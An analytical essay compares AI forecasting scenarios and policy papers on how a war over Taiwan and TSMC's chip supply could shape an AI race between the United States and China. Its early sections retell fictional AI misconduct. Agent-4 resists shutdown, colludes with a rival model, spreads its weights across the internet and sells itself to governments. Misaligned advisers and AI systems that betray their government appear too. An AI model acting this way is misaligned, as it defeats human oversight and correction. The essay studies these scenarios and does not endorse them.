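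China may hold off from attacking Taiwan because DeepCent's progress gives it hope of keeping up, and so less reason to risk a war. DeepCent's next model is mildly superhuman by early 2028, and AI advisers in Beijing recommend building weapons to match America's. The advisers are misaligned too, and by 2029 they would rather make a deal with Agent-5 than fight it.

### The slowdown ending: preparations for an invasion that never happens

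In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. But the president has used the Defense Production Act to move most of the other companies' compute to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. AI systems do all the research on both sides, so China can no longer count on brilliant human researchers to make up for its shortage of chips.

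China fears that the American lead will become insurmountable. It wants both countries to slow down and considers war if the United States refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". This is the story's most direct statement about an invasion, and it implies that the plan is older than the dispute over AI. A footnote to the passage cites *Superintelligence Strategy* for the argument that something like nuclear deterrence also applies to AGI.

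Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither side wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the available ways to check the other's compliance, so they do nothing. The United States tightens its export controls again and requires all chips to contain tamper-resistant hardware that reports their location.

The danger of war returns in February 2028, when OpenBrain's model warns the president that if he tries to win outright, China may fight to stop him, possibly with nuclear weapons. China is already making vague threats. The president tries to win anyway, assuming that China may not go to war and that he could probably make a deal before a war turned nuclear. War does not break out, and in July 2028 the two countries sign a treaty their AI systems negotiated. Chip factories start making processors that can run only AI systems that comply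 with the treaty.

AI 2027 does not name the factories, but most of the world's AI chips could hardly be replaced within months without TSMC, so its fabs have evidently survived. Around 2030, protesters in China bring down the government in a bloodless coup, helped by AI systems that have betrayed the Party. Elections follow, and countries join a world government under American control. The threat to Taiwan presumably ends when Communist rule does, although the scenario never returns to the invasion plans or the island's status.

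The slowdown ending is weak evidence that China would hold back, because it was written to show how people might stay in control of AI and avoid a catastrophe. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI, considers the race ending the only realistic path in the story. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he writes that the slowdown ending contains many "wildly optimistic miracles", but he does not mind them because he reads the ending as an exercise in hope.

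### The 2026 follow-up: an attack on a data centre

AI Futures Project's second takeover story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the 2027 timetable but changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The story has no Taiwan scene, although a country does attack American compute.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with DeepCent's model. After both countries shut it down, it spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil. On 4 December 2027, Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the strike a defensive measure to slow the intelligence explosion. Russia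 and China warn that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. By the end of the year the main powers have signed a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for some months. Data centres reopen gradually as inspectors get better ways to check them and factories produce chips that can run only the AI system enforcing the treaty. Making enough of those chips takes nearly a year. The peace therefore depends on working chip factories, as it does in the slowdown ending.

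Taiwan is also missing from the list of closest allies that Washington invites to join the committee overseeing its leading AI project. The list includes Japan, South Korea, Germany, France, Israel and the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Aschenbrenner left Taiwan out of his inner circle of allies too. Both omissions are odd, given how much the American project depends on Taiwan's factories.

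Iran's choice of target makes sense so late in the race, when installed chips matter more than those a fab has yet to make. The Pentagon's plan in *AI 2027* is also to strike data centres, and the story's list of future weapons includes small drones that agents could smuggle into a country and launch at these sites.

### Why the authors leave out a war

AI 2027 never shows the hawks losing the argument over Taiwan. Some readers found this hard to accept. One reasoned that if Beijing believed the scenario, it should start a blockade immediately, since nothing else would even out China's and the United States' access to chips within a few years.

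The way the authors wrote the story probably explains part of why it has no attack. They asked at each stage what would happen next, and a story built from likely steps can leave out an event that is likely overall. If China had a one in five chance of attacking at each of four moments, peace would be the better guess every time, but the chance of at least one attack would be 59%. These odds are invented, and the authors give none of their own for a war over Taiwan. The absence of an attack suggests only that they thought it less likely than not at each stage, which is compatible with a large risk across the whole period.

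War is also hard to write about in this kind of detail. The AI Futures Project follow-up has its treaty hold largely because that version is easier to model, according to its main author, who considers it plausible that the treaty would collapse and a world war would begin. In a comment on the story, Kokotajlo finds its rapid move from upheaval to a grand treaty a little too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. He adds that the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

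These remarks concern the follow-up, but the same difficulty would have arisen in *AI 2027*. An invasion in 2026 or 2027 would have turned a story about AI research into one about naval battles, sanctions and nuclear threats. The month-by-month estimates of AI progress would then have had much less basis.

### How well the omission fits the story's own logic

The hawks make their case in August 2027, too late for an attack on the fabs to change much. Superintelligence is four months away in the race ending, and American companies already have seven times as much compute as China.

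An attack in mid-2026 would do far more damage, because by then about 70% of the compute that exists in August 2027 has not yet been made. OpenBrain needs that compute, since a shortage of compute for experiments is the main limit on its research in September 2027. Without TSMC's output, the intelligence explosion would probably come later.

China would gain time from this, but not a lead. If American companies had about 70% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 as well, they would have more than 17 million H100-equivalents to China's 3 million. Huawei's chips were adding less than a million a year.

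The General Secretary's best opportunity to attack therefore comes before he is convinced that he needs to. In mid-2026 he has only just started taking AGI seriously, and he would have to risk a war with the United States over a technology he distrusted until recently. By the time he is frightened enough to fight, the fabs matter much less. This is the best reason in the story for why he doesn't attack, although AI 2027 does not state it explicitly.

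In 2026 China also still has the option of theft, which succeeds and keeps DeepCent within a few months of OpenBrain. By August 2027 theft no longer works, but China has more to lose in a war. It has put 60% of its AI compute on one site, and the Pentagon is drawing up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. An attack on Taiwan might give the US president the justification he needs to carry out those plans, though he might still hesitate to bomb a data centre beside the largest nuclear power station in the world.

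AI 2027 is less convincing about threats against Taiwan. China wants a treaty throughout the second half of 2027 but has little to offer in exchange. Threatening a blockade would give it leverage, even if stopping the fabs could no longer decide the race. The White House is relying on a historic stock market boom to reassure a public that dislikes AI, and a blockade could end that boom in a day. China could also make the milder threat of a quarantine. Its negotiators never try either, and AI 2027 does not explain why.

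An attack would also change the course of AI development, so its absence matters to the plot. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can shut Agent-4 down because it has a lead to give up, and it recovers afterwards because it has five times DeepCent's compute. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks for AI 2027's compute forecast to be revised to allow for China cutting off America's supply from Taiwan, which the commenter thinks could leave the two countries with about the same amount of compute. Neither would then have a lead to give up for safety if its AI proved to be misaligned, and the result would be a disaster.

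The story's figures do not support equality by the end of 2027 because American companies already have so many chips. A longer interruption could narrow the gap, and the commenter's point about safety does not require exact equality, because even a smaller American lead would make it harder for OpenBrain's committee to vote for a slowdown.

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that forecasters who expected AI to take off in 2027 could reasonably ignore a war not caused by AI, since there was little time for one to start. Some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 now have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. On that timetable, Xi might well act against Taiwan before he pays serious attention to AI. American companies would still need several more years of TSMC's output, so an attack would harm their lead much more than the one the hawks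 propose in August 2027.

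## Scenarios written to recommend a policy: Superintelligence Strategy, Anthropic's 2028 and AI 2040

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers going to war to stop the United States from getting too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published a month before *AI 2027*, argues that a great power in this position would turn to sabotage. It was written to advise governments, as were Anthropic's *2028* (2026) and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

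A scenario written to recommend a policy can leave out a war that a forecast would have to consider. But all three proposals depend on a supply of AI chips, and TSMC currently makes most of them. Superintelligence Strategy recommends moving production to the United States in case China invades Taiwan. Anthropic's 2028 recommends widening an American lead that depends on Taiwanese factories. AI 2040 recommends that the United States and China agree on limits and track nearly every AI chip.

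### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When Superintelligence Strategy came out, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

The argument in Superintelligence Strategy starts with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger people everywhere. Either way, the first state has reason to stop the project, and AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A government that bids for AI dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which gives it a reason not to try. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

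Intelligence agencies would first spy on a rival to find out what it was building and where. Insiders could then secretly tamper with training data or model weights, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than intended. Superintelligence Strategy compares this covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the attacker could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or on nearby power stations.

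Physical strikes on data centres come after that, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They argue that burying data centres would offer little protection, because it would add years and great expense to construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it and then retaliate. But under MAIM, a threatened state has to act before its rival finishes, when all the rival has done is train a model.

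Superintelligence Strategy acknowledges that this arrangement might not be stable without some effort. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build AI infrastructure far from cities and make data centres more transparent. If the arrangement worked, no country could race ahead alone, and AI would develop more slowly, on terms that rivals could tolerate, with more time for safety research.

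### The main objection: a rival may not know when to strike

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reduces the case for MAIM to three claims and reviews the criticism of each. The claims are that China would fear American artificial superintelligence (ASI) enough to attack, that it could attack successfully, and that Washington would believe its threat to do so.

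The fear is believable because Americans express the same fear about China. Lawfare quotes a former adviser to President Biden who would not want to live in a world where only China had AGI. It also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", who said neither country could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage.

China's ability to time an attack properly is much more doubtful. A company can automate its research without changing anything outside the building, whereas a missile test is visible from space. An intelligence explosion might also be over in months. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance, since the same data centre can both serve customers and train a successor model. A government that fears acting too late has to attack early and on weak evidence, so MAIM could cause the kind of crisis it is supposed to prevent.

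Sabotage may also do too little, because real companies could cut their data centres off from outside networks, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. An attacker would then have to rely on insiders or missiles.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address the problem of timing by arguing that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies to decide whether an attack is justified. Inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. This would help a great deal if both governments let the inspectors in, but a government that does so has already accepted a form of arms control, and reaching that point is the hard part. MAIM is most dangerous before inspections begin, and the two countries are in that period now.

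### An invasion of Taiwan as a threat to the supply of chips

Superintelligence Strategy, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, treats Taiwan mainly as a supply problem. It warns that China may invade this decade, and that this would be catastrophic for the West's position in AI because the West gets its most advanced AI chips from the island. It therefore recommends that the United States secure its supply chain and make AI chips at home. This advice belongs to the part of the strategy about economic and military competitiveness, which is kept separate from deterrence.

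The proposal is sensible as insurance whatever China's reason for invading, since the United States would need chips even if the attack had nothing to do with AI. The difficulty is building the capacity in time. In December 2026 TSMC was still adding to its American plans, with another $100 billion of investment (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). Hsiao's doubt that the American plants will matter before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage applies here too. Packaging would also have to move along with the fabs.

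Moving production to the United States would also change both governments' incentives. Each new American fab reduces what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan, and perhaps also its willingness to fight one. An attack on the island's factories would do less damage to American AI every year, so if Beijing wanted to attack them for that purpose, it would do better to attack early.

### Whether a state that can sabotage data centres would still attack fabs

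If MAIM works as described, China has little need to attack Taiwan to stop the United States from building superintelligence. Sabotaging a data centre would harm the project directly and at once, and China might be able to deny responsibility. Shutting down TSMC would leave every installed chip running and ruin the most valuable industry on an island that Beijing wants to govern.

The case for attacking fabs gets stronger if China needs to hold the United States back for years. Companies can keep repairing cooling systems, restarting training runs from saved copies and replacing broken chips as long as new chips arrive. An attacker would have to keep finding ways into the data centres or cut off the supply of replacements. Attacks on fabs would then complement attacks on data centres by keeping American companies from buying more chips to replace the ones destroyed.

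Chinese leaders might also consider Taiwan's fabs a less dangerous target than a data centre in Texas. A missile attack on the data centre would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whereas the United States has not promised to defend Taiwan, though an attack there could still start a war with the United States. The United States has no equivalent option, because China's own chips are made on the Chinese mainland.

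China could also disrupt the supply of chips without invading Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include chip factories among the places insiders could covertly sabotage. A contaminated production line or a series of unexplained faults could deprive American companies of months of chip output. A government that already had agents and hackers working against data centres would probably try this long before it sent troops. The *Lawfare* article also links the zero-sum view of AGI, including MAIM, to the danger that Taiwan's chip industry becomes a target.

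MAIM therefore makes an invasion of Taiwan over AI less likely, provided that sabotaging data centres is easy and does lasting damage. If American companies learn to protect their data centres well, the fabs become more attractive targets again.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic disagrees with the premise that no country could get far ahead. In its paper of 14 May 2026, it argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if Washington acts soon. It expects transformative AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028, and sketches two versions of that year.

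In the first version, American officials have tightened export controls, enforced them against smugglers and made it hard for Chinese companies to distil American models. American models are one to two years ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a far more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and the United States can use its lead to press Beijing to cooperate on safety and trade.

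In the second version, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese chip production is still weak, but Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies have kept up through distillation and American chips that they buy under licence, smuggle or rent abroad. These chips serve the Chinese market, so Huawei and Alibaba can send older chips to overseas data centres and win customers with low prices. China has also adopted AI across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States, which shifts the balance of power in China's favour.

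The two versions differ because of compute, which Anthropic expects to matter even more as AI systems take over the research. It thinks the American lead in compute is already growing, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. It believes talented researchers and stolen outputs have so far kept Chinese labs close despite that lead.

Anthropic's 2028 mentions Taiwan once, listing it with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States as democracies whose companies built the technologies in advanced chips. Neither of its two scenarios includes a blockade, an invasion or even a period of tension around the island. Yet in the first scenario, the compute gap grows partly because new American and allied chipmaking capacity opens, so the good outcome depends on Taiwan's factories running for at least two more years.

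Before Anthropic's paper came out, the magazine Domino Theory started from the premise of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will reshape the balance of power. It argued that, if so, events in the Taiwan Strait could change the course of AI, because American companies depend on TSMC. Anthropic's paper does not make this point.

Anthropic's recommendations would do nothing to protect those factories or replace them. Anthropic asks the government to close the loopholes in export controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres partly meets the first request.

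These policies would also help Anthropic's business. Chinese companies sell cheaper models that compete with Claude, and export controls make those models harder to improve. Rules against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. This commercial interest doesn't make the paper's claims about compute wrong, but it may help explain why the paper leaves out Taiwan, since tighter controls are harder to argue for once readers ask whether they would give Beijing a reason to attack. But Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the safety of the factories that supply it, so Taiwan could be missing just because the paper's subject is narrow.

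### Would a large American lead deter an attack?

In its account of the first version, Anthropic calls America's AI advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It gives this claim one sentence and doesn't say whose aggression it means or where, though Taiwan is an obvious case.

Other parts of the paper offer some support. Anthropic argues that a state can deploy a new AI capability such as autonomous targeting within weeks, so a lead of a year or two in models could become a lead in weapons. It also expects better AI to strengthen American cyber defences. A Chinese general who believed these claims would be less confident that an invasion would succeed.

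That helps once the lead exists. When Anthropic published the paper, it put the American lead at no less than several months and described 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. Beijing can read the paper too, and would have the same reason to act early as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect sabotage at this point.

Anthropic has a partial answer to this. It objects to calling the competition a race because there is no finish line after which one side has won. Without a finish line, there would be no last chance to attack. But Anthropic also describes a self-reinforcing lead, in which better models attract allies and talent and help build even better models. Beijing might see that kind of lead as much the same as a finish line.

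It is hard to say which of Anthropic's two versions of 2028 would be safer for Taiwan. In the first, which Anthropic prefers, China fears falling permanently behind and gets few chips from TSMC, so it has a stronger motive to attack and less to lose. In the second, China relies on American chips that TSMC makes, so stopping the factories would hurt its own companies. It also trails by only a few months and has no need for desperate measures. But its armed forces are stronger than in the first version, and its hackers have got into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. If Beijing wanted the island for political reasons, it might be more confident of taking it in the second version.

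Anthropic also wants a lead because it thinks a close race would make companies and governments careless about safety. AI Futures Project shares that fear but doubts that a lead would solve the problem. *AI 2040* predicts that the winner will not have much of a lead and will not slow down alone to reduce the risk. AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei, understand the danger but keep going because they consider themselves the lesser evil.

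### AI 2040: an agreement in 2029

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues at AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. They recommend that governments carry out their proposal, Plan A, but do not expect this to happen. The consequences they describe are what they predict would follow if governments did carry it out.

In AI 2040, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The agreement delays superintelligence until 2040, when according to AI Futures Project it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI companies have to publish their research. Governments can therefore see what everyone is doing, and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders, so no country has a secret lead for its rivals to fear.

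The agreement works by controlling chips. In the short summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments track 98.5% of AI chips at audited locations called "whitesites". They need one to two years to develop ways to check each other without relying on trust, and they have about ten years before someone could build up compute that nobody can track. AI grows quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, the world stops advancing AI once systems are as capable as human geniuses, works on preventing misalignment, and then puts millions of these systems to work.

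Tracking 98.5% of chips leaves 1.5% unaccounted for. In *AI 2027*, the world has about 83 million H100-equivalents in August 2027, and 1.5% of that would be about 1.2 million. A secret project of that size could be dangerous, but it would compete with legal projects that have far more compute. Plan A is meant to tolerate some cheating.

Plan A also has the two countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI compute. A government that broke the agreement would therefore risk losing the chips it needed to benefit from cheating. The idea is close to MAIM, but *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the fear of sabotage to restrain countries that have no agreement, while Plan A uses it to help enforce one. Open research and audited sites would also help with detecting violations, which is the weakest point of MAIM.

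AI Futures Project wrote this as a story because of a test it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who supports a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible scenario in which it works, and will often find problems by trying. The introduction mentions Taiwan only once, when it compares this test to the American military's detailed war games about the island. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) complains that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals, including *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Situational Awareness*, in comparable depth. Anthropic's *2028* would benefit from the same treatment, because a writer describing how the American lead grows from several months to two years would have to decide what China does in the meantime.

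### Plans B, C, D and S

AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four alternatives, which it presents as the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the co-authors, had already used the letters A to D in a 2025 essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The plans there differ in how much political will exists, and *AI 2040* probably uses the letters in much the same way:

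- **Plan B:** There is no strong international agreement, but the US government makes a longer American lead a top priority. This buys perhaps one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** The government does little. The leading company spends its own lead, a matter of months, on making its systems safe.
- **Plan D:** The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, and a small group of worried employees does what it can.

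Plan S would delay superintelligence much longer than Plan A. In the AI Futures Project discussion of the scenario, one participant describes Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Replying to another critic, the project said Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

Plan B resembles what Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want. It is probably the worst of these plans for Taiwan, because China would see the American government openly trying to pull ahead with chips made 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. Plans C and D would alarm Beijing less at first, but China might still panic if an American company got close to superintelligence.

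### What Plan A would need from Taiwan's factories

Plan A calls for a great deal of new compute. Governments try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and AI improves mainly because companies build more data centres. The reasoning seems to be that inspectors can count chips but not new algorithmic ideas. The plan delays superintelligence by ten years, and for much of that time it depends heavily on factories making advanced chips in large numbers.

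The concentration of chip production in Taiwan would help inspectors. A government that wants to know where every AI chip is has to start counting at the factory, which is easier when one company makes most of them. A war would make counting harder even after it ended, because the United States and China would each build up their own production as fast as they could, probably in secret, and neither would have a reliable count of the other's chips. The two countries would also find it hard to negotiate an agreement in 2029 if they had fought over Taiwan in 2028.

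Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that, under the rules of the exercise, America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when there is something to gain. China could therefore ask for American concessions on Taiwan in return for accepting inspections, and an American president who believed that superintelligence could kill everyone might be tempted to agree.

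A deal of some kind looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024, when Aschenbrenner dismissed early treaties. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi. As the title suggests, the two countries are still far from agreeing to slow down, and even further from agreeing to leave their data centres open to destruction by each other.

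If the agreement failed, the fabs would matter again, because each side could destroy the other's data centres and the country that could replace its chips faster would recover first. While TSMC remained in Taiwan, that country would probably be the United States, so China would have a reason to strike the fabs as well as the data centres.

Some participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* would rather restrict the supply of compute than expand it. One of them estimates that heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years even if research on algorithms continued. A stricter version, a form of Plan S, would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. Secret projects would then be more dangerous than under Plan A, because 100,000 hidden chips would give a much larger advantage in a world with few others.

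Dismantling the supply chain would remove the AI-related reason to attack Taiwan's fabs, though China would still claim the island. Taiwan would also lose much of its most important industry, and the United States would have less reason to defend it. Taiwan's government would have good reason to oppose such a deal, but the United States and China could well negotiate one without consulting it.

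## Scenarios in which a Taiwan war comes before AGI

Plan A in *AI 2040* needs factories to mass-produce chips for years after the 2029 agreement. A war over Taiwan, which might have nothing to do with AI, could stop most of that production before the two governments had agreed on anything. Writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters publish, have argued that race narratives neglect this possibility, and some have written scenarios in which a war or a blockade comes first.

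### The argument from overlapping dates

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes the fullest case that a war could come first. It uses a forecasting model that AI Futures Project had just released. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median dates were 2031 for an automated coder and 2034 for superintelligence. (An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up.) If superintelligence is eight years away, China has that long to attack Taiwan for reasons that predate the AI race.

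The post lists signs that a Taiwan war might come before AGI, none of which depend on what Xi Jinping thinks about AI. China is building special barges for beach landings, much like the artificial harbours the Allies used in Normandy, and it practises landings with civilian ferries. It exercises around the island so often that it could quickly turn an exercise into a blockade. Its leaders may think the next few years are their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi was 72 when the post appeared, and he would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

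The author claims no expertise on China and does not argue that a war is likely, and cites prediction-market odds of a little over one in three for an invasion before 2030. The author objects that forecasters leave out a risk this large. The AI Futures Project's forecasts did not mention a conflict, and in another scenario China blockaded Taiwan only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The author would like forecasters to say when they ignore such shocks, and preferably to estimate how likely they are.

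This argument holds without a precise date for either event. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive at any time between 2028 and 2040, and that China could attack Taiwan at any time in the same period, has to allow that either could come first.

### Chips, concessions and a late awakening

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would almost certainly slow AI down everywhere, because one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. It cites a report that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which the world's output of processors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A commenter objects that the second, gloomier view dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona fab was running. The author is unsure which country would come out ahead, but doubts that China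 would gain much by capturing the island, because a good part of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and they would have little reason to cooperate.

The factories might also survive and become something to bargain over. China could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for concessions. The United States might relax its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. American officials who did not expect AGI might see these as small concessions for peace, or even welcome a new market for American companies.

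Such a settlement could do more for China's AI industry than conquering the island would. The United States could stop selling chips, but it could not take back knowledge of how to make them. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have to cooperate, though, and Chinese engineers would need years to put the technology to use.

American or Chinese leaders might instead realise the importance of AGI while already at war. The author expects assassinations, secret government projects, and attacks on fabs and data centres, with little room for safety research or any agreement on AI. But the two countries might also sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI came much later. The author does not say which effect would be stronger, and that probably depends on how much of each country's compute survived.

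### What readers objected to

The post originally said that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. After Kokotajlo complained in the comments that this misrepresented his forecasts, the author changed it to "some of" the forecasters. The author also conceded in a footnote that readers should give the argument less weight if they are fairly confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030. This dependence on timelines is the argument's most serious weakness, because the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less likely a war is to come first.

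Another reader thought the dispute over median dates hardly mattered, because Kokotajlo's own forecasts gave at most a 27% chance of an automated coder by January 2028. An invasion in January 2027 would therefore probably come before one. The reader expected the American government to respond to an invasion by merging the leading AI companies. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government pools the companies' compute to make up for a pause. If it had already merged them, it could not do this later.

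One reader objected that discussions of an invasion ignore what Taiwan might do. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme until the late 1980s, and its cruise missiles might be able to reach the Three Gorges Dam. If Taiwan could threaten that much damage, Beijing might not attack. Others replied that conventional missiles could hardly break so much concrete, and that Taiwan would have to import equipment for a nuclear programme. China would probably attack if it discovered the programme.

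Taiwan could more easily wreck its own fabs. One reader recalled reading about a US-Taiwanese plan to make them permanently unusable if China took the island. That might deter an invasion meant to capture the fabs, but not one launched for political reasons.

### An invasion in late 2026 that ends the chip supply

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), published within days of *AI 2027*, depicts an early war over Taiwan. The story keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war in 2025 grows into a depression, and many AI companies fail. By early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan, and OpenBrain reuses old ones.

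China invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned, because its older and smuggled chips are not enough to keep up with OpenBrain. The United States wants to avoid a war, and many of its politicians no longer care much about Taiwan because the country imports so little from it. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory, so China does not get the chips it wanted. China and the United States both start building giant foundries, which will take more than four years.

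AI keeps improving for a while in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*. By early 2027 DeepCent has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher, but thousands of copies speed up research only threefold because the copies think too much alike. In the United States, the president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself. By the end of 2027, progress has become very slow. Yitz hopes campaigners can use the time to persuade the American and Chinese leaders to limit new chip production by treaty.

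Yitz calls the story semi-plausible and in many ways horrific, and it is optimistic mainly in that superintelligence is delayed. The war is only partly unrelated to AI, since the shortage of AI chips determines when China attacks. It may not come before AGI either, because most people in the story believe by late 2026 that AGI has been achieved, although many experts disagree.

The AI Futures Project had invited people to write alternatives to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo replied that this one was the best so far but fell short of the group's standard, mainly because it ended too soon. He accepted that the chip slowdown would prevent AGI in 2027 and asked what would happen in 2028 and 2029.

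The story gives reasons to think the delay would be temporary. Its researchers believe they can make AI about 100 times more efficient, which would have the same effect as having 100 times as many chips. The new foundries would open in about 2031, and two hostile countries would then each have a huge chip factory. Another commenter thought both countries might reach similarly unsafe models by 2030 even without Taiwan. If only one of them then slowed down to make its AI safe, the other would have the more powerful system, which nobody could trust.

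Events have not followed Yitz's timetable. The trade war did not lead to a depression, and American companies want more Taiwanese chips than they can get. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party made large gains in Taiwan's recent local elections, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*.

### A blockade by inspection in April 2028

Another writer tried to write a Taiwan scenario that would not end in disaster. In April 2028 the Chinese navy surrounds the island in something between a blockade and a quarantine, threatening to seize or sink any departing ship that refuses inspection. Aircraft leaving Taiwan have to land in mainland China first, and China threatens to bomb the runways of any airport that lets a plane evade this rule. Taiwan complies. The United States imposes more sanctions but takes no military action. Taiwan's trade falls by about 5% and its air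 travel by 20%.

Beijing acts because it considers Taiwan's government a threat to its own legitimacy. After six months of negotiations, Taiwan recognises Beijing as its legitimate ruler and gives it an immediate veto over new laws. The island otherwise governs itself for ten years, and then Beijing tightens its control, roughly as it did in Hong Kong.

AI plays no part until near the end of the ten years, in the late 2030s, when superintelligent AI systems persuade most countries, including China, to adopt new forms of government. Taiwan's democracy then no longer looks like a threat to Beijing. The author gives a negotiated agreement without casualties a 25% chance and thinks the scenario is probably too optimistic.

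The scenario leaves open who gets Taiwan's chips. During the blockade, China avoids taking chips that American rules forbid it to buy, but hints that this will change. After the agreement, China could use its veto to stop Taiwan from passing new limits on sales to the mainland, and it could threaten another blockade. American AI companies would then depend on factories under growing Chinese influence throughout the decade before superintelligence. The author admits to being confused about how access to chips would change, though that access could easily decide who leads the race.

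In June 2026 China began what it calls "law enforcement" patrols off Taiwan's east coast, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026). Taiwan looks less willing to comply than in the scenario. In August its navy and coast guard held their first joint anti-blockade drill, escorting a ship standing in for a merchant vessel while a minesweeper cleared the way into port.

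### Three wars at once

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* considers a much larger conflict, in which a war over Taiwan joins the wars over Ukraine and Iran. China would act because the United States was overstretched, with forces committed in Europe and the Middle East. The author notes that Washington has moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. Xi's target of military readiness by 2027 suggests the date. An American victory in Iran could make China less likely to act, by giving Washington more control over the oil that China imports.

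The author imagines a complete victory for Russia, China and Iran, or at least one large enough for China to gain firm control of Taiwan. Economic warfare would burst an American AI bubble, and China's AI industry would lead the world by 2030 or earlier. The author asks whether the war and the crash could happen together, but does not work out the steps.

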